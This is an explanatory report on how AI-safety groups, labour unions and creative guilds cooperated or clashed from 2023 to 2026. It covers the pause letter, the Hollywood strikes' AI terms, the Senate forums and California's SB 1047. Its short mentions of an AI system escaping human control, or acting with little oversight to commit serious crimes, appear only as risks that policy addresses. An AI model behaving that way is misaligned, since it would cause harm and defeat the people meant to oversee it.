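# Alliances between AI-safety groups, labour unions and creative-sector organisations, 2023 to 2026

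## The groups, their aims and the quarrels of early 2023

Since 2023, organisations that warn of catastrophic harm from artificial intelligence (AI) have at times campaigned with labour unions and with guilds, artists' associations and rights-holders' bodies in the creative industries. Most of the documented joint campaigns took place in the United States, though the copyright disputes also extend to Britain and the European Union. Some allies only signed a joint letter to officials, while others lobbied together for months for a single bill. The partners have different sources of funding and want different things from AI law, and in the spring of 2023 several researchers who cared about AI's treatment of workers publicly criticised the safety groups.

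### Three kinds of organisation

AI-safety groups are advocacy or research organisations concerned mainly with large-scale harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the open letter of March 2023 that asked for a pause in AI development. In May, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco published a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Encode Justice, a youth organisation now called Encode, first campaigned against biased algorithms and later took up catastrophic risk as well.

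These groups are funded by gifts and grants. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, Elon Musk's charity, the Musk Foundation, gave the Future of Life Institute about $4.2 million in 2021, which made it the institute's largest listed donor. The groups' leaders answer to a board and, in practice, to donors, rather than to a voting membership. The groups can therefore change course quickly but have few people to bring to a picket line. They want developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, to test them for dangerous abilities before release and to be liable if one causes a catastrophe. SB 1047, the California bill that unions and actors came to support in 2024, was an attempt to make such duties law.

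Unions are funded by dues, and their officers answer to members who can replace them. The AFL-CIO is the main federation of American unions, the Teamsters organise truck drivers and warehouse workers, and SAG-AFTRA represents screen actors and other performers. Unions want the right to bargain over AI before an employer installs it, and limits on workplace surveillance and on algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, time and score work. None of these demands would require frontier models to be tested. European unions have secured some of them in written agreements. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites a survey of service-sector unions in which 20 per cent reported a collective agreement that deals with AI and 42 per cent reported talks. It also describes a 2024 agreement between the Danish union 3F and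 Hilfr, a platform for hiring cleaners. Hilfr accepted the cleaners as employees and took responsibility for its algorithm's decisions, which cleaners can now challenge through the Danish labour-dispute system.

Creative-sector organisations ask for consent, credit and pay when companies train AI on their members' work or copy a performer's voice or face. Over 40 British bodies, including the Society of Authors, the Association of Illustrators and the Publishers Association, have campaigned together since December 2024 as the Creative Rights in AI Coalition. An American counterpart, the Creators Coalition on AI, followed in December 2025. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) discusses these campaigns alongside the class action *Andersen v. Stability AI*, in which artists allege that training image generators on their work without consent is mass infringement. Members' subscriptions fund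 most of these bodies, but the Society of Authors answers to writers and the Publishers Association to companies, so they can agree that an AI firm should pay for a book but disagree about who keeps the money. SAG-AFTRA and the Writers Guild of America, whose 2023 strikes were partly about AI, are both unions and creative guilds.

AI researchers had their own tradition of activism, usually through open letters. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, counted more than 8,000 signatures on a 2015 letter for safe and beneficial AI, and 4,500 from AI and robotics researchers on another about autonomous weapons. In 2018 some 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the company's work for the US Defense Department, and Google let the contract lapse. Belfield attributed much of this success to the researchers' bargaining power, because companies were competing for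 a small number of skilled people and needed to keep them. A letter that anyone can sign does not carry the same bargaining power.

### The letters of March and May 2023

Shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published its open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) puts the number of signatories above 30,000. PC Gamer relayed a report of false signatures in the names of Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the institute began to verify each new name. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that it did not want to ban AI research in general or products already on the market.

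The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote the paper, objected within days. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they argued that the harms of AI are already present and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They agreed with parts of the letter, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but said these were overshadowed by "fearmongering and AI hype", as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful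 than GPT-4, and that the letter's priorities suited the institute's supporters. She called ignoring present harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

The people who put labour at the centre of AI policy in March 2023 were the safety groups' opponents. A union official looking for allies among AI researchers would have found a much closer match in the "Stochastic Parrots" researchers than in the safety groups.

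On 30 May the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that the more than 350 signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field. One reader in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Statement on AI Extinction* liked the brevity because it made a broad coalition easier to build. It did, but the statement committed signatories to no law, test or payment, so the head of a company that regulators might soon restrain could sign without giving anything up.

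### Whether talk of extinction distracts

The critics argued that talk of extinction diverts limited attention, research money and legislators' time from people whom AI is already hurting. Bristow and colleagues collected their complaints in detail. Critics held that the safety camp had out-organised them in recruiting students and placing sympathisers in influential posts, and that its story helped companies hire people who would go on to build harmful products. They also said that the people worried about extinction were mostly well-educated white men from affluent backgrounds, whom ordinary algorithmic harm would reach last. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature*'s editors similarly dismissed what they called fearmongering about existential risk as unconstructive.

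In *AI Safety* (2024), Deepak P went beyond the complaint that safety talk is a distraction and argued that the word "safety" can itself do harm, because a system may pass every safety test and still set gig workers' pay at unsustainable levels or reject job applicants for reasons that correlate with race. Governments had asked developers to share test results with officials but had said little about letting the people affected see how decisions were made. The argument about labels is good, and it anticipates what a union would ask of any "safe AI" law. His claim that safety talk had already distorted the EU's AI Act is weaker, since it rests largely on comparing the wording of a 2021 draft with that of a December 2023 press release.

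Defenders of the safety groups had several answers. *Big bang, low bar*, written partly against the *Nature* editorial, appeals to a rule of risk management: the worse a possible outcome, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Others denied that the two sets of concerns compete. Bristow and colleagues found that both camps distrust the companies, blame competitive pressure and weak accountability, and support many of the same policies. Their underlying disagreement is over how likely an AI system is to escape human control, and a coalition can tolerate that if the bill it is considering helps either way. By October 2023 the Future of Life Institute had moved some way towards its critics. It published a joint letter with Encode Justice, included in its *FLI Open Letters*, asking for three US policies to address both present harms and emerging threats.

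Researchers can test whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries about AI, at least in individuals. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. A control group read no headlines, while each of the other three groups read five headlines with short lead texts about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and job loss, or AI's benefits. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

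The table shows the change in average rating associated with the existential headlines. The adjusted P value corrects for the large number of hypotheses tested, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as evidence of a real effect.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
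| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm and, on most measures, no less worried about immediate harm. Every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. In Study 2, though, the rated impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, and the adjusted P value was just above the usual threshold for significance. The drop did not recur in Study 3, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one drawn at random. "No consistent evidence of distraction" is therefore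 a fair reading, and a more cautious one than the paper's title. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, went much further and treated the distraction claim as false.

The experiments reveal little about organisations. A participant can give both dangers a high score, but a foundation cannot give the same money to both a laboratory studying rogue AI and a centre for injured warehouse workers, and a legislator's aide who spends the week on frontier models has not spent it on surveillance at work. This competition for resources was the critics' complaint, and an online survey using five headlines cannot settle it. Hoes and Gilardi also did not examine what a union does when a safety group asks for its help.

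Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who work for campaign and policy organisations, tested messages on 1,063 respondents for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They concluded that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more than messages about extinction. They also argue that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation. If they are right, the safety groups had a practical reason to seek out unions, whether or not they had changed their minds about present harms.

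### Work as a safety question

By 2025 some AI researchers were arguing that the two agendas belonged together. In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) hold that their colleagues have concentrated on misuse and rogue systems, while the greatest immediate danger may be the loss of economic dignity and control over one's working life. They argue that firms move to AI where it does skilled work at a much lower marginal cost. They cite research finding 21 per cent fewer online job posts for writing and coding after ChatGPT appeared, and 17 per cent fewer for image creation after image generators appeared. As the supply of a skill grows, they argue, its price falls, and the workers who have it lose bargaining power while the owners of the AI companies gain.

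People influence their societies partly because institutions need their work. Hazra and colleagues suggest that replacing human labour could erode that influence, along with the direct control people have through votes and purchases. Mass unemployment could then lead to the loss of human control that safety groups fear, even if no machine rebelled. From this they derive a programme that a guild could support: help for displaced workers, collective licensing of copyrighted work, royalties for creators whose work trains AI, and a seat for workers in AI policy. However, this is a position paper, and a fall in freelance posts does not show that workers have lost political influence. The programme also contains little of what the safety groups were asking legislators for at the time.

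*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) is a roadmap, but it comes closer to an actual bargain between the parties because it specifies what each side would give. It proposes a "big-tent coalition" of unions, journalists, academics and online communities that would negotiate jointly over the information AI companies need. Safety advocates would contribute money and lobbying. In return, they would get material that powerful models have never seen, which auditors want for testing and coalition members hold in large amounts.

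### What holds an alliance together

Sociologists have studied this kind of partnership for decades. Their best-known American case is the 1999 protest against the World Trade Organization (WTO) in Seattle, where union members and environmentalists marched against the same meeting. In *Coalitions of Contention*, Levi and Murphy (2006) used successful and failed attempts at partnership there to explain what they call event coalitions, which organisations form around a single protest. They found that common interests and a shared description of the problem were necessary but not sufficient. Leaders also had to see a gain from pooling resources, and to convince one another that they would keep their promises and settle the inevitable quarrels. In *Housing coalition dynamics*, Lima (2021) describes a scale of coalitions that runs from adding a name to a manifesto to forming a permanent, separate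 organisation with its own staff, members and funds.

Groups can form an alliance without sharing a philosophy. *Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017) describes a study of the American campaign for clean food in the late nineteenth century. Western farmers joined because they feared Eastern big business, temperance women because they thought impure food led to drink, and a consumers' league because it saw women as guardians of the household. Loose alliances can work with such mixed motives, but close ones, with shared planning and frequent meetings, need more agreement.

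Four tests separate an alliance that held from one that only assembled:

1. A partner spent something scarce on the other's cause, such as money, staff time, strike days or credit with legislators.
2. Support ran in both directions.
3. The alliance survived the offer of a separate deal, a concession that meets one partner's demand and leaves the other's unmet.
4. The partners renewed it for a later campaign.

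*Blue-Green Coalitions* (Gould, Lewis and Roberts, 2004) reports that the unions supplied most of the money for the Seattle protests, and that the dockworkers' union shut down the port of Seattle and many others on the west coast. It is less clear that the unions spent this money on the environmentalists' cause. Union speakers talked about wages, imports and sweatshops and mentioned the environment only briefly, while the environmental groups talked about logging, endangered species and modified crops and said about as little about labour. The two sides had little direct contact. The Direct Action Network, a loose body of smaller groups that planned to blockade the meeting, did much of the coordination, and YES! Magazine's *The Battle in Seattle, 15 Years On* describes palpable tension between it and the union leadership.

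Unions had often joined environmental causes, especially local ones, but Gould and colleagues found that environmentalists said little about plant closures, lost benefits and stagnant pay, while expecting unions to support them on wilderness and energy. Unequal funding can also distort an alliance. Van Dyke and Amos cite the Ogoni of Nigeria, who played down their central demand for indigenous rights and autonomy to win the backing of Greenpeace, the Sierra Club and Amnesty International. A small artists' association whose partner has a wealthy donor could likewise end up playing down its main demands.

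The separate deal came within eighteen months. Vice-President Dick Cheney invited union leaders to the White House and asked them to support oil drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge and thousands of new power plants, both of which promised jobs. The administration also wanted labour's help against the Kyoto climate treaty, and tighter fuel-efficiency standards were discussed too. Unions lobbied against the environmentalists on all four issues. Industry had used jobs to divide the two groups before. During the debates on the Clean Water Act in 1977, Ford published a study forecasting that new fuel standards would put 75,000 car workers out of a job.

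People close to the Seattle alliance disagree about whether it was ever renewed. Engler (2002), in *Building Labor Internationalism*, saw it threatening to fracture the day after the main march, when the Steelworkers' president turned from speaking of the wrongs done to workers worldwide and pointed to an American flag. A labour writer looking back after ten years in The Nation's *Labor's Legacy* admitted setbacks but thought the fair-trade coalition had, on the whole, filled the political space it opened. The Wisconsin Labor Environmental Network, a quieter alliance, did better in this respect. It lasted ten years, during which its member organisations began to act on issues on which they had never taken a stand. Unions had lent it support staff and means of communication, and as that help dwindled, old disagreements and failures of communication ended the network.

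## The 2023 Hollywood strikes and the AI terms in writers' and actors' contracts

While the safety groups and their critics argued over open letters, Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike, partly over AI. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) struck for 148 days from 2 May 2023, and SAG-AFTRA's film and television performers struck for 118 days from mid-July. Both unions negotiated with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the major studios and streaming services. They won detailed rules on AI, which they have since extended to 2030. In their own accounts of the strikes, the unions do not credit any AI-safety group with helping.

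### What the writers asked for and got

AI took up a few lines in the WGA's long list of demands, most of which concerned streaming pay, staffing and length of employment. The guild's *The Campaign* (2023) sets out its proposals, the studios' 1 May offers and the final agreement. The guild wanted to ban using AI to write or rewrite scripts, using AI output as source material, and training AI on scripts written under the contract. The studios rejected all three proposals and offered an annual meeting to discuss advances in technology.

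The guild credits the strike with changing the studios' minds, and the timing is consistent with that. Before the strike, the studios had refused to make a counter-offer on several demands. From mid-July to late September, they had neither writers nor performers for most scripted productions. The guild estimates that the whole package rose from $86 million a year in the studios' May offer to $233 million in the settlement, compared with the $429 million the guild had wanted. The studios may also have found the AI clauses easier to concede than the streaming payments, since none of the AI clauses sets a fee.

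The rule on writing credit depends on three terms in the writers' contract. Literary material is what a writer writes, source material is an existing work such as a novel, and assigned material is what a company gives a writer to work from. AI-generated text counts as none of these, and an AI system cannot be a writer. Without the rule, a studio could have generated a rough script, called it source material and hired someone to adapt it for less money and a smaller credit. A writer quoted in LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry* said that AI output, unlike a book, "does not stand on its own".

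Residuals, the payments for later showings, depend on credit. Until 2026, a television writer credited with an episode's script but not its story received only part of the fixed residual. WGA (2026) estimates that ending this practice raises the payment by 44 to 54 per cent, depending on the episode's length. If studios had been able to credit a story to a machine, they would have saved a similar amount.

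Studios may still generate scripts with AI, because the guild did not get the ban it had asked for. But the credit rule removes much of the financial reason to do so, since an AI draft cannot reduce the credit of the writer who reworks it. A company must also tell a writer if any material it hands over contains AI-generated text. Writers may use AI if the company agrees and they follow its policies, but the company cannot require them to use it. The writer whom LAist quoted described this as leaving room for future uses, but added that "every writer I know loathes it".

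The two sides did not settle whether writers' material could be used to train AI. The guild won neither a ban nor a payment, but it reserved the right to argue that such use breaks the contract or the law.

### Consent and pay for actors' digital replicas

SAG-AFTRA did not oppose generative AI going into its talks. In the union's magazine that spring, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, its executive director and chief negotiator, said that earlier technologies had contributed to members' work and that generative AI could too if properly regulated (SAG-AFTRA, 2023). Formal talks began on 7 June and ended without a deal on 12 July.

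The proposal that did most to make AI an issue in the strike concerned background actors, or extras. According to the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards*, the studios wanted to scan them, pay them for half a day and then use the scans for any purpose, including training AI. This is the union side's account, which the studios disputed at the time. The union wanted informed consent and fair pay whenever a producer made a digital replica (a computer-made copy of a performer's voice or likeness) or altered a performance with AI.

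SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023) describes the terms the union obtained for "employment-based" replicas, which a producer makes with the performer's physical participation, usually a scan, while employing that performer on a film or series. The producer must give 48 hours' notice of the session and obtain consent in a passage that the performer signs or initials separately. The producer generally needs consent again to use the replica, with a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use. This second consent is not needed if the scene stays substantially as scripted, performed or recorded.

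An "independently created" replica depicts a recognisable performer whom the producer has not hired for that film. The producer must bargain for it and obtain signed consent, except where the First Amendment protects the use, as it may in satire or a biographical drama. The 2023 contract set no minimum price. For either kind of replica, consent continues after the performer's death unless the performer limited it. If the performer died without giving consent, an authorised representative can give it, or the union can if no representative can be found.

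Pay for an employment-based replica follows the work it replaces. The producer estimates how many days the performer would have needed to shoot the same scenes in person, and pays the performer's daily rate or the contract minimum, whichever is higher, for each day. AMPTP's *2026-30 SAG-AFTRA Agreement Wage Tables* (2026) put the minimum for a performer hired by the day at $1,283 from July 2026. Suppose that a producer scans an actor on that minimum on a day when she has no other paid work, and then uses the replica in scenes that would have taken her three days:

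| Item | Calculation | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning session | 1 × $1,283 | $1,283 |
| Use of the replica | 3 × $1,283 | $3,849 |
| Total before residuals | | $5,132 |

If her usual rate were $2,000 a day, she would earn $6,000 for the use alone. She would also earn residuals if the replica stayed in the finished film and a live performance used the same way would have earned them.

The weak point is that the producer estimates the number of days. The estimate must be in good faith and rest on objective criteria, but if the producer decides that the scenes needed two days instead of three, the actor on the minimum loses $1,283. She earns nothing extra if the replica appears in a scene she also performed in person. Performers on large flat fees receive no additional pay for replicas either. To use the actor's replica in a different film, the producer must ask her again and negotiate a new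 fee of at least the day rate.

Background actors gained a similar right to notice and consent, and they receive a day's pay for a scan if they are not otherwise working. Producers cannot use their replicas to avoid hiring the number of live background actors the contract requires. The scan fee is $231 at the 2026 rate, so the limit on replacing them probably matters more than the fee.

"Synthetic performers" are AI-made figures that look human but do not resemble any particular person. Consent cannot protect actors against them, because there is nobody whose consent a producer would need. The 2023 deal required producers to notify the union and bargain over payment, "if any", when they used one in a human role that a union member would otherwise have played. If a producer typed an actor's name and a facial feature into an AI system to make a figure with that recognisable feature, it had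 to get the actor's consent. The parties agreed only to meet regularly and discuss whether performers should be paid when their work is used to train AI.

### The doubts of 2023

Critics of the deal focused on its exceptions and vague phrases. A lawyer in Backstage's *Unpacking SAG-AFTRA's New AI Regulations* asked whether "editorial discretion" would let studios completely change an AI character's purpose later. Members asked whether the word "reasonably" weakened the promise of a specific description. Although nobody had yet taken the clause to arbitration, SAG-AFTRA told them it was confident that an arbitrator would require a specific description, and that a replica for a whole series would need one for each episode.

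The union's national board approved the agreement with 86 per cent in favour, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Summary of Agreement, Including Details on AI Protections*. SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Update* (2023) gives the members' result of 5 December as 78.33 per cent to 21.67 on a turnout of 38.15 per cent, so about three in ten eligible members voted yes. The percentages do not separate objections to AI from objections to pay. In announcing the result, SAG-AFTRA (2023) said that nobody should mistake "robust debate" for a lack of unity.

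The sceptics had found real gaps in the AI terms. In 2026 the union negotiated a narrower definition of "scripted", because a producer could have altered a scene without asking the actor and justified it with a later script the actor had never seen.

### Who stood with the strikers

The unions' accounts of the two strikes describe no organised role for an AI-safety group. The WGA thanked its members and its "union siblings", and Crabtree-Ireland thanked the other entertainment unions at the press conference that TheWrap reported. These thanks are weak evidence about individuals, and people worried about human extinction from AI may well have joined a picket line. But if a group had contributed money, staff or organisers, it would have had good reason to publicise this, as would a union trying to show broad support.

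The demands had little in common either. The Future of Life Institute's proposed pause would have left every studio free to use the models already on sale. The unions wanted limits on what an employer could do with those models, and their contracts do not bind AI developers. The strikes were therefore not a joint campaign, but they gave the performers' union a reputation for having won something on AI, which made it a more attractive ally later.

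### The Senate forums of autumn 2023

That autumn, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, invited union leaders and people worried about catastrophic risk to meet. He and three other senators, one Democrat and two Republicans, held nine closed sessions called AI Insight Forums between September and December. Fortune (2023) counted 165 guests. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) counts 13 people from unions among the 127 who attended the first seven sessions.

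The first forum met on 13 September, while both strikes were under way. CDIA, a trade association, published a guest list that included Meredith Stiehm of the Writers Guild's western branch, Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO and Charles Rivkin of the Motion Picture Association, which lobbies for the studios that Stiehm's members were striking against. Elon Musk also attended, as did Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit critical of the technology industry. More than 65 senators came to listen but could not ask questions. When Schumer asked whether government had a role in regulating AI, every guest raised a hand, but the question was too broad to reveal disagreements between unions, studios and AI companies.

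On 24 October, Amanda Ballantyne, director of the AFL-CIO's Technology Institute, and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, took part in the same session on innovation. According to Miller, the sharpest disagreement was over how much regulation was reasonable. Justine Bateman, a filmmaker who belongs to three Hollywood guilds, complained that Stiehm was the only artist among the 43 witnesses so far.

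Five unions attended the forum on work on 1 November. Bonnie Castillo of National Nurses United asked Congress to require employers to show that a technology is safe and equitable, instead of leaving nurses to prove harm. Her proposal resembled the rule safety groups wanted for frontier developers, who would have to test a model before release, because both put the burden of proof on the company. But Castillo was talking about software that hospitals already used to replace nurses' judgment, and she also wanted a legal right to bargain over it.

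Crabtree-Ireland spoke on 29 November at a session on transparency and copyright. In his written statement, he called AI "an existential threat to workers, and humans". The phrase could have come from a safety group, but his requests concerned his members' trade. He wanted a federal property right in one's voice and likeness, and consent and payment before anyone trains AI on copyrighted work. He cited a recent example from the vote on the actors' contract, when somebody circulated a fake of him saying things about the deal that he did not believe. He endorsed the draft NO FAKES Act, a Senate bill against unauthorised replicas. The Motion Picture Association's lawyer, at the same session, was not ready to support the bill and wanted stronger protection for free speech.

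Ballantyne returned on 6 December for the session on "doomsday scenarios". The other guests included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both leading signatories of the pause letter, and Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of losing control of AI. Schumer began by giving each of the 17 guests 30 seconds to state a "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Bourgon's was in double digits. Several guests said zero, and Russell told Miller that these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in the matter. Okezue Bell of Fidutam, a civil-society group, said the main argument was over whether to concentrate on superhuman AI or on nearer dangers such as discrimination and disinformation. Some guests held that dealing with the nearer dangers would reduce the later ones, which is roughly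 the argument a safety group would need to get a union's help.

The senators chose the guests, so the groups' attendance together is not evidence of an alliance. The AFL-CIO's technology specialist twice met prominent people from the safety camp at the forums, but Miller's account mentions no joint proposal. When Schumer's working group later published its recommendations, SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, welcomed the calls for legal protection of voice and likeness and for transparency about training data.

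The unions continued to lobby together. On 7 May 2024, performers, writers, directors, stage and film crews and a Teamsters local appeared in Albany to support three New York bills. The bills covered consent and legal representation in digital-replica contracts, job protections tied to film tax credits, and labels on advertisements that use synthetic media. SAG-AFTRA described the bills as building on the contract fight. It named no AI-safety group among those present. California passed its own digital-replica laws later that year with SAG-AFTRA's backing.

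### From video games to the 2026 contracts

The film and television agreement did not cover video games, where companies could copy a voice from recordings made for one character and use it for others. SAG-AFTRA's video-game performers struck in July 2024, with AI as the main unresolved issue, and suspended the strike in June 2025 after reaching a deal, which members ratified the following month. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, a law firm's commentary, treats the AI provisions as the agreement's most notable change, ahead of higher wages and new safety protocols. The agreement requires consent and disclosure for replicas, and it lets performers suspend their consent during a strike so that companies can't use their replicated voices to make new material.

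Film and television contracts gained a similar protection in 2026, when both Hollywood unions renewed their main agreements without striking. The writers focused mainly on a health fund under severe strain, but they kept their 2023 AI terms and added one on training. The performers changed their AI terms much more, as the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out.

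| Matter | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Writers: credit, disclosure, choice to use AI | AI text earns no credit; companies disclose it and cannot make writers use AI | Unchanged |
| Writers: training | Guild reserves its legal claim | Claim kept; notice and, on request, discussion when a company licenses scripts for training |
| Actors: replica made without a scan | Definition required physical participation | Same protections as a scanned replica |
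| Actors: independently created replica | Consent, but no minimum fee | Day rate as the minimum, plus residuals where a live performance would earn them |
| Actors: dubbing into another language by replica | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that begin filming from July 2027 |
| Actors: replicas during a strike | No specific rule | No use where consent is required and the actor could refuse to work |
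| Actors: synthetic performers | Notice and bargaining | Producers must also show "significant additional value" |
| Actors: training | Regular talks | Notice and, on request, discussion of some licences |

The rule on scanning changed because producers can now build a replica from footage they have already shot. Under the old definition, they might have argued that such a replica was not employment-based. The actor in the earlier example would still be paid $3,849 for three days' use, but would receive no session fee without a scanning session. A producer that sells a replica remains responsible for how the buyer treats it, unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the contract's terms in writing. Producers who want a scan must have a business reason that they could state, but they need not volunteer it.

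The new language on synthetic performers came after months of publicity about Tilly Norwood, an AI-made "actress". According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, no union could have won an outright ban. Producers instead agreed that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it adds significant value to the film, even compared with a digital replica of a real actor. "Do not intend" is weak wording for a contract, and the two sides could disagree about what counts as "significant". The remedy is stronger, because the union can take a breach to arbitration and seek more than the wages of the actor whom the synthetic performer replaced. Producers can therefore no longer assume that those wages are the most they would owe.

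Members of both unions approved the new contracts by large majorities. The writers voted 4,282 to 456 in favour in April, or 90.38 per cent (WGA, 2026). The performers voted 91.42 per cent in favour in June, on a turnout of 19.25 per cent, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. Their margin was much bigger than in 2023, but only about 18 per cent of eligible members voted yes, down from 30 per cent.

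Neither contract guarantees anyone payment for AI training. A studio that licenses scripts to train a commercial generative system must tell the writers' guild and, if asked, discuss the terms, including any payment to writers. The performers' clause is narrower, applying only when a producer is paid to license performances to an unaffiliated company that is training a publicly available commercial system. A studio that trains a model for its own use, or lets a sister company do so, does not have to notify the performers' union under that clause.

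## How unions and actors came to back SB 1047 in California in 2024

In September 2024, SAG-AFTRA ran its first campaign on AI outside its own industry, asking California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco had introduced the bill, and two of its three outside sponsors were AI-safety groups. It dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and systems acting without supervision, and did not include protections for actors' faces or voices. Several other unions and more than 125 people from film, television and music also supported it. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, twelve days after signing two bills that SAG-AFTRA wanted for its members.

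### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The only other models it covered were those made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and costing more than $10 million. Encode Justice told legislators that no publicly known model was yet that large. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million figure, apart from adjustments for inflation.

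The bill also set thresholds for harm. "Critical harm" included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar gravity counted, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not. The definition would not have covered a studio replacing its extras with digital replicas.

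The bill would have required developers, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol describing how they would test it for danger. Before releasing the model, they would have had to run those tests and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. They could not have released it if an unreasonable risk remained. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

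Only the attorney general could sue under the bill. If a developer's violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 per cent for a later violation. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders. A court could judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care by comparing its safety protocol with those of companies that had built similarly powerful models.

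The whistleblower clause was the part of SB 1047 closest to ordinary labour law. Developers and their contractors could not stop employees from taking concerns to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner, or punish them for doing so. An employee needed reasonable cause to believe either that the developer was breaking the bill's safety rules or that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. Developers also had to give staff an anonymous way to report problems internally, with monthly updates on the company's response.

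In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet about risks that no law yet covered. The Assembly's Judiciary Committee cited them in July when it extended the bill's whistleblower protection to risks that broke no law, according to the legislative analyses reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). The demand for this broader protection therefore came from the industry's own staff, and the committee's discussion of the clause mentions no union.

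### The August amendments

The Assembly's changes to the bill "drastically" narrowed what developers had to do, according to the Senate's final analysis. The table compares the early July version with the one that reached Newsom.

| Provision | Early July | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid such a risk |
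| State oversight | A new Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | No division; a nine-member board approves another agency's rules |
| Developer's yearly report | Certified under penalty of perjury | A signed statement |
| Fines for breaking safety rules | Possible for any violation | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Who could sue | Attorney general, and the Labor Commissioner over whistleblowers | Attorney general |
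| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |
| Prices | Developers and cloud companies publish them and treat customers fairly | Removed |
| CalCompute, a public computing cluster | The state's technology department creates it | A consortium plans it, if the legislature provides money |

Many of these changes addressed objections from Anthropic, one of the few companies likely to fall under the law. Anthropic then wrote in a letter that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", and the campaign's website quoted the letter under *What people are saying*. Most other opponents did not change their position. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the added flexibility and clarity but still found "substantial problems" with the bill's basic design.

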